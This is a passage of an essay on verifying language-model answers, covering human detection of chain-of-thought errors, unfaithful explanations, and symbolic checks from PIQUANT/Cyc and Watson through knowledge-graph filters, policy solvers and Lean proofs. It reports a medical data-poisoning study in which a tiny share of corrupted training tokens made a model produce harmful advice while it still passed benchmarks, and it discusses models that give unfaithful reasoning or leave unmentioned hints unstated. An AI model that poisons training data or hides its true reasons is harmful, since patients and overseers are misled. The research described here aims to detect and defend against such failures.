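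In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied which flaws people notice in a model's reasoning. They planted errors in chains of thought about moral questions that involved pictures, then asked 800 people, each of whom saw one example, whether the reasoning contained an error. People reported an error in 69% of the chains with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39% of those that omitted an important step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the chains that had none, so some of the correct reports were probably lucky guesses. A confident tone made people less likely to report an error but did not change how much they said they trusted the system.

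Missing steps were also the most common flaw in the reasoning models produced on their own. Moral judgments are not factual questions, and people may be better at spotting gaps in a subject they know. But a hint the model doesn't mention should be even harder to notice than a missing step, because the argument may look complete without it.

A clearer layout might help people catch errors in a model's reasoning. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) had models divide their solutions to mathematical problems into steps that each contained everything a reader needed to check it. Users could click on a step to see what it depended on, or correct it and have the model continue from there. The models solved as many problems as before, and users rated this format more useful and easier to use than ordinary chains of thought. Given Palod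 and colleagues' results, these ratings are weak evidence that people catch more errors, but the format is at least designed to get readers to check the reasoning, not just follow it.

### Traces and justifications

Clancey found that a faithful trace of MYCIN's rules might not justify its advice, and a language model's faithful account of its reasoning might not justify its answer either. In Young's experiment, every hint pointed to an answer that was meant to be wrong, so a model that wrote "the professor says C, so I choose C" was faithful but almost always mistaken. The statement was still useful because a reader could see how weak the reason was. Readers may not be able to see this in longer reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that a check can fail on faithful reasoning simply because the reasoning is too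 difficult for the checker.

The opposite problem, a persuasive justification that isn't faithful, has become much more common. Expert systems gave reconstructed explanations only if somebody designed them to, but a language model produces unfaithful justifications without anyone intending it, and in the same format as its faithful ones. The model's account of carrying the 1 looks as trustworthy as its account of taking the square root of 64, and researchers told them apart only by experimenting on the model's internal states.

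An unfaithful explanation matters less when the reader can check the argument. Anyone can confirm that 36 and 59 make 95 by carrying the 1, whatever method the model used. A program can check every step of a formal proof, so nobody needs to know how the model found it. But most people who ask a model for its reasons can't check the answer themselves. They have to treat the explanation as evidence of how the model works, and an unfaithful explanation is poor evidence of that.

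## Explicit knowledge as a check on statistical answers, 2003 to 2026

A program can sometimes check a language model's answer when people can't. Since the early 2000s, researchers have paired programs that find or generate answers statistically with programs that test those answers against explicit facts and rules. Testing an answer often takes less knowledge than finding it. For example, Chu-Carroll, Ferrucci and colleagues note in *Hybridization in Question Answering Systems* that people who don't know what a gray wolf weighs can still reject an answer of 300 tons.

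### PIQUANT and the population of Maryland

The wolf example was meant to justify a feature of PIQUANT, an IBM program that competed in NIST's TREC contests in 2002 and 2003. PIQUANT searched news articles for answers, using several methods in parallel. One relied mainly on hand-written rules, and another on statistics learned from thousands of questions. *In Question Answering, Two Heads Are Better Than One*, by Chu-Carroll, Czuba and colleagues, reports a test of the combination on 453 questions from the 2002 contest. Each method alone, searching one collection of articles, answered about a third correctly. Together, with extra texts to search, they answered 44.4% correctly.

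PIQUANT also used Cyc, Lenat's hand-built store of common sense, to test answers that were numbers. For the question "What is the population of Maryland?", the check worked like this:

1. PIQUANT ranked its candidate answers. The top one was 50,000, from the sentence "Maryland's population is 50,000 and growing rapidly."
2. It sent Cyc the kind of quantity (a population), the subject (Maryland) and the candidate (50,000).
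3. Cyc's own figure was 5,296,486. A candidate within 10% of that would have counted as "in range", and PIQUANT would have become more confident in it. This one was "out of range", so PIQUANT discarded it.
4. PIQUANT tried its next candidate, 5.1 million, which was about 4% below Cyc's figure. It gave this answer with high confidence.

The figure of 50,000 came from an article about nutria, a rodent. The sentence matched the question almost perfectly, so better grammar rules would not have helped. If Cyc had no figure, it returned "don't know" and PIQUANT left its ranking unchanged. This avoided the closed-world assumption, which treats missing facts as false and so can produce a wrong "no".

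Chu-Carroll, Prager and colleagues report in *A Multi-Strategy and Multi-Source Approach to Question Answering* that the check raised PIQUANT's share of right answers only from 35.6% to 35.8%, a gain of one question in 500. PIQUANT consulted Cyc on just three questions, and Cyc had relevant information only for the one about Maryland. After the team improved the system, PIQUANT consulted Cyc on 16 of the same 500 questions, and the check rejected 122 wrong candidates and no right ones. It was much less reliable at confirming answers, since it approved four right top answers and three wrong ones. A number can be close to the true value and still be wrong, but one a hundred times too small is almost certainly wrong.

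In later use, PIQUANT consulted Cyc on about 4% of questions. PIQUANT already had the right answer to two thirds of those, and a bug spoiled the check on the rest. The check could have helped with about 13% of questions if PIQUANT could have translated more of them into Cyc's terms. False entries in Cyc were a minor problem compared with its gaps and the difficulty of turning an English question into a query.

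### Watson's bets

PIQUANT also estimated how likely each of its answers was to be right. In the 2002 contest it replaced its 147 least confident answers with "NIL", the correct reply when the articles contained no answer. This gave the correct reply to 29 of the 46 questions without an answer, but it also replaced nine right answers. Several members of the team then worked on Watson, which beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 and depended much more heavily on confidence estimates.

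A *Jeopardy!* contestant who buzzes in and answers wrong loses money, so it is better to stay silent when unsure. According to the Computing Community Consortium (2011), Ken Jennings answered 62% of the questions during a long winning streak and got 92% of those right. The IBM system that the Watson team started from in 2007 had leveled off at 14% precision. By late 2010, Watson was consistently playing at the level of human winners.

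*Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) describes how Watson generated many candidate answers, mostly from text. Looking up the answer directly in a database worked for fewer than 2% of clues. Separate scoring programs measured different kinds of evidence for each candidate, such as whether it was the right type of thing, whether the dates fitted, and how closely a passage matched the clue. A statistical model trained on old clues then combined these scores into a probability that the candidate was right. Watson therefore weighed explicit knowledge as evidence, whereas PIQUANT could eliminate an answer based on a check against Cyc.

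Watson's best-known mistake shows what it gained and lost by weighing evidence in this way. In the category "US Cities", a clue asked for the city whose largest airport is named after a World War II hero and whose second largest is named after a battle. The answer was Chicago, but Watson gave Toronto. eWeek's *IBM's Watson Wins in Jeopardy, Needs Lessons in U.S. Geography* reports that Chicago was its second choice. David Ferrucci, who led the project, explained that Watson gave little weight to the category's name. The error probably also arose because several American cities are called Toronto and the Canadian one has a baseball team in the American League. A strict rule requiring a US city would have eliminated the Canadian Toronto. But *Jeopardy!* categories are often puns or loose hints, so strict rules about them would also have eliminated right answers to other clues.

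IBM's *Watson, 'Jeopardy!' champion* explains that Watson normally buzzed in only when its confidence was high enough. This clue was the final one of the game, which every contestant has to answer, though each chooses how much to bet. Watson's confidence was about 30%. IEEE Spectrum's *Watson AI Crushes Humans in Second Round of Jeopardy* reports that it bet $947 of its $36,681. At 30% confidence, that bet loses $379 on average, while betting everything would lose almost $15,000. Watson's low confidence limited the damage from a false answer, though a single clue can't show whether Watson was well calibrated.

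### What Lenat and Marcus wanted

By 2023 language models could answer far more questions than Watson, but they had no separate store of facts against which to test their answers. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, proposed Cyc for that purpose. They listed 16 abilities that a trustworthy general AI should have. Some are forms of reasoning, such as deduction, induction and analogy. Others include speed, broad knowledge, an understanding of other people's beliefs, and ethical principles that users can inspect. These bear most directly on truthfulness:

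- **Explanation.** Repeated "why?" questions should lead to basic facts, each with a known source.
- **Negation.** Failing to conclude something is different from concluding that it is false.
- **Quantifiers.** "Every Swede has a king" means one king for everybody, but "every Swede has a mother" means many mothers.
- **Revision.** New information should change earlier answers, and for some critical uses the system should notify people who received the old ones.
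- **Knowledge of its own limits.** A system should not present wild guesses as confidently as well-supported answers.

These requirements conflict with speed. A knowledge graph, which stores facts as triples such as (Austin, capital of, Texas), is quick to search but can't express the difference between the two sentences about Swedes. Cyc's language can express that difference, as well as what one person thinks another believes, but nobody has found a fast general method of reasoning in such a rich language. Lenat wrote in a footnote that Cyc's team had quietly turned off its general theorem prover about ten years earlier, after it timed out on more than a million consecutive queries.

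Cyc relied instead on more than 1,100 specialized reasoning programs, each with its own way of storing knowledge. One handled relations like "is located in". To establish that Austin is in the Milky Way, a theorem prover would have to follow a long chain of places. The specialized program worked out all such chains in advance and could look up the answer in one step. When Cyc was too slow at a new task, its engineers asked human experts how they avoided long chains of reasoning, and often wrote another specialized program. This was practical, but people had to supply methods of reasoning as well as facts.

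Lenat and Marcus also acknowledge that valid reasoning from Cyc's entries can lead to a false conclusion, because most of the entries are true only by default. People usually love their children, and someone who loves a child usually smiles when the child first walks, but both rules have exceptions. They write that Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long. If each step held 99% of the time and the exceptions were independent, all hundred would hold only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). The conclusion might still be true if one step failed, and Cyc also looks for opposing arguments, but a complete record of a long argument's steps doesn't necessarily make the argument strong.

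They proposed that the language model handle tasks that need broad knowledge and fluent English. Cyc would challenge the model's false statements, derive new consequences from true ones, and record the reasons. Cyc could also generate millions of training statements for language models that are too obvious for anyone to write down, such as that people believe cats can breathe.

Lenat and Marcus give one example from practice, a project with the Cleveland Clinic in which statistical analysis suggested links between mutations in patients' DNA and their diseases. Many of the links were spurious. Cyc looked for a chain of causes that could explain each link, such as a mutation that affects a gene, then a protein and eventually the bones. These chains often predicted something else about the patient, such as slightly raised vitamin D, which researchers could check against the records. This was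 a better test than plausibility alone because the prediction could fail. Lenat and Marcus don't report how often the predictions failed, and most of their other ideas were still plans.

### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the general case against building human knowledge into AI. According to Sutton, researchers have repeatedly put what they know about a subject into their programs. This helps at first, but progress then levels off, and a more general method that can use more computation overtakes theirs. Chess programs that searched enormous numbers of moves beat programs designed around human understanding of the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook those based on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Sutton concluded that researchers should give programs ways of making discoveries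 instead of building in what people have already discovered.

The history of question answering mostly supports this. After four decades of work on Cyc, language models trained on ordinary text could answer a far wider range of questions than Cyc could. The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that successful learning systems also contain human ideas. For example, people designed image recognition networks to assume that an object is the same wherever it appears in a picture. His point about design is fair, but it doesn't justify trying to write down millions of facts.

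Sutton's argument is much weaker against using explicit knowledge as a check, because the methods he favored, search and learning, need some way to tell good results from bad ones. The rules of chess determine who has won, but no equally simple rule determines whether a medical answer is true, so somebody has to provide a standard.

Vinay Chaudhri thinks the standard should be a public database of formal knowledge. He formerly worked at SRI International, whose system did best in Project Halo. In Undark's *How to Solve AI’s ‘Jagged Intelligence’ Problem* (2026), he argues that models make absurd mistakes because they infer how the world works from data instead of having clear rules. Developers and AI agents could consult the database, regulators could inspect it, and language models could help write it. Chaudhri admits that earlier attempts were inconclusive.

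Chaudhri gives mathematics as one of the main examples of laboratories making their models reliable by adding explicit rules, but the record is less clear. Google DeepMind's system reached the silver medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad partly by writing proofs for a program to check. The following year, a Google DeepMind model reached the gold standard working entirely in ordinary language, as one would have expected from Sutton's argument. Chaudhri also writes that the database could give users a mathematical guarantee against idiotic mistakes. That guarantee would hold only if the entries were true and covered the question, the conditions that failed in the Houston and cholera examples.

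The computer scientist Artur Garcez made a related case in The Conversation in 2025, in *Neurosymbolic AI is the answer to large language models' inability to stop hallucinating*. He wants to combine neural networks with formal rules, some supplied by people and others extracted by the system from what its network has learned. A rule that things outside get wet when it rains would apply to objects the system had never encountered, so the system could learn from less data. Garcez expected such a system never to hallucinate. But a chair on a covered porch stays dry, and a system that applied the rule to it would reason validly to a plausible but false statement. Extracting rules from a network makes them easier for people to inspect, but it doesn't make them true.

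### Screening medical answers

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) tested a knowledge graph as a filter. They first replaced only 0.001% of a model's training tokens with medical misinformation, which made the model more likely to produce harmful statements. The model still did as well as an uncorrupted one on the usual medical benchmarks, so a hospital that relied on those benchmarks would not have noticed the problem.

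One filter extracts the medical claims from a model's answer, turns each into a triple, and searches for a match in a graph of established medical relationships. Suppose a model recommends metoprolol, a heart drug, for asthma. The filter would search for a triple close to (metoprolol, treats, asthma), find nothing, and flag the answer as possible misinformation.

The filter caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Its F1 score, which combines that figure with the share of alarms that were correct, was 85.7%, which implies that about one alarm in five was false. The filter had a far larger effect than PIQUANT got from Cyc, and it doesn't depend on what caused the model's error.

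But the filter flags claims that are missing from the graph, which brings back a mild form of the closed-world assumption. A new and effective treatment would be flagged until somebody updated the graph. The filter also checks only the claims an answer makes, so it can't detect omissions. "Tetracycline treats cholera" would presumably match the graph, so the filter would pass MYCIN's advice even though it left out the fluids the patient urgently needed.

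### Turning a policy into logic

Triples cannot express the conditions and exceptions in an insurance contract or a company's rules on leave. Bayless and colleagues (2025), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, used a richer logic for such documents. A language model translates the policy into formal rules, which a person can inspect and correct. When a chatbot answers a question about the policy, language models translate the answer into the same logic several times. The system checks whether the translations mean the same thing. A solver, a program that searches for ways to satisfy a set of logical conditions, then tests the result against the rules.

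A solver can check whether policy P implies answer A by looking for a situation in which P is true and A is false. If none exists, A follows from P. QA3 proved its answers in essentially the same way in 1969.

Suppose a shop's policy reads "Customers can return unopened items within 30 days." A literal translation is

unopened ∧ days ≤ 30 → refund

A chatbot then tells a customer that an unopened item qualifies for a refund after 40 days. The solver finds that the rule neither supports nor forbids this, because it covers only the first 30 days. Most people would read the policy as allowing returns *only* within 30 days, and if the translation includes that "only", the chatbot's answer contradicts the policy. The solver's logic is correct in both cases, but the verdict depends on how a person or model interpreted the policy's wording.

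Bayless and colleagues report "soundness" above 99%, meaning that their system almost never approved a statement that did not follow from the policy. This is a measured rate that includes translation mistakes, which makes it more useful to a customer than soundness in the logical sense. The rate alone does not show how helpful the system is, because a checker that approved nothing would score 100%. Requiring several translations to agree reduces false approvals but also leaves more correct answers unapproved.

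### Proofs that a machine can check

Mathematics provides the strongest evidence for combining generated answers with a symbolic check. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a version for the proof checker Lean (Scott Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, October 2026). The proof implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as every problem in a large class with no known fast solution. Complexity theorists had worked on the conjecture for more than twenty years. One of them, Dana Moshkovitz, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

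Lean is a programming language in which people or models can write definitions, theorems and proofs. Its kernel, a relatively small program, checks that every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and results it has already checked. If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal theorem follows from the axioms, even if the author guessed the proof after thousands of failed attempts. This guarantee is much stronger than the medical filter's or the policy checker's, because a mathematical theorem doesn't depend on a patient's condition or on rules that only usually hold.

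The kernel can't check whether the formal theorem is the one people meant. The Unique Games Conjecture is about puzzles in which a solver gives every variable one of k labels. Each constraint links two variables, and for every label on one it allows exactly one label on the other. The conjecture is that for any small positive numbers ε and δ, there is some k for which it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which some labeling satisfies at least a share 1 − ε of the constraints from puzzles in which no labeling satisfies more than a share δ.

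To prove this, one converts known hard problems into such puzzles, and the conversion has to be fast. If the Lean definition of "NP-hard" omitted the speed requirement, the theorem would become trivial, because the conversion could take as long as it needed to solve the original problem and then output one of two ready-made puzzles depending on the answer. Lean would accept a proof of that theorem, and it could still be named "Unique Games Conjecture" in the file.

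Smaller conventions can cause the same trouble. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, and Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0. The statement "a − b + b = a" is therefore false when a is 2 and b is 3, even though it always holds in school algebra. For an important result, experts read the final statement and every definition it depends on. This takes far less work than checking the proof, and mathematicians largely agree on what the definitions should be.

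The proof partly supports both sides of the earlier argument. As Sutton would expect, the new construction came from general methods and a lot of computation rather than a store of expert rules. Explicit logic, which Lenat and Marcus wanted, made the result certain. But Lean checks proofs with a few general principles of reasoning, without a huge collection of facts about everyday life.

### From writing rules to checking translations

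Language models have removed much of the expense that Project Halo's teams faced, because they can write formal statements themselves. They were bad at it only a few years ago. Lenat and Marcus asked GPT-3 to translate into Cyc's language a question about whether "you" had touched something blue in Paris on a particular day. GPT-3's translation looked plausible at first glance, but it had the date touching the object and left out "you". Models have clearly improved a great deal since then, since one can now write a Lean proof of a famous conjecture.

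A language model's mistranslation can still produce a well-formed rule with the wrong meaning, just as a misunderstanding between an expert and a knowledge engineer could in earlier systems. Bayless and colleagues repeat the translation and compare the results, which catches random errors but not a misreading that all the translations share, such as an "if" that the policy's author meant as "only if".

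Lenat and Marcus suggested a test that uses Cyc's existing entries. Cyc can turn an entry into English, a language model can translate the English back into Cyc's language, and software can compare the result with the original. Developers could then measure how often a model makes mistakes and train it to make fewer. The test works only for statements whose correct translation is already known, and Cyc's somewhat stilted English is probably easier to translate than a real policy. For anything new, a person still has to check that the translation means the same as the English. Translating each new rule back into English, as TEIRESIAS did in the 1970s, makes that check easier.

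A symbolic check therefore saves more work when it covers more reasoning for each translation that people have to read. It saves a lot of work on a long mathematical proof, because a few experts can check one statement and its definitions and leave the rest to Lean. A company policy is also manageable, since somebody can review its rules once and use them for years. A chatbot's answers are harder to check because each one needs a new translation, and nobody will read thousands of those a day.
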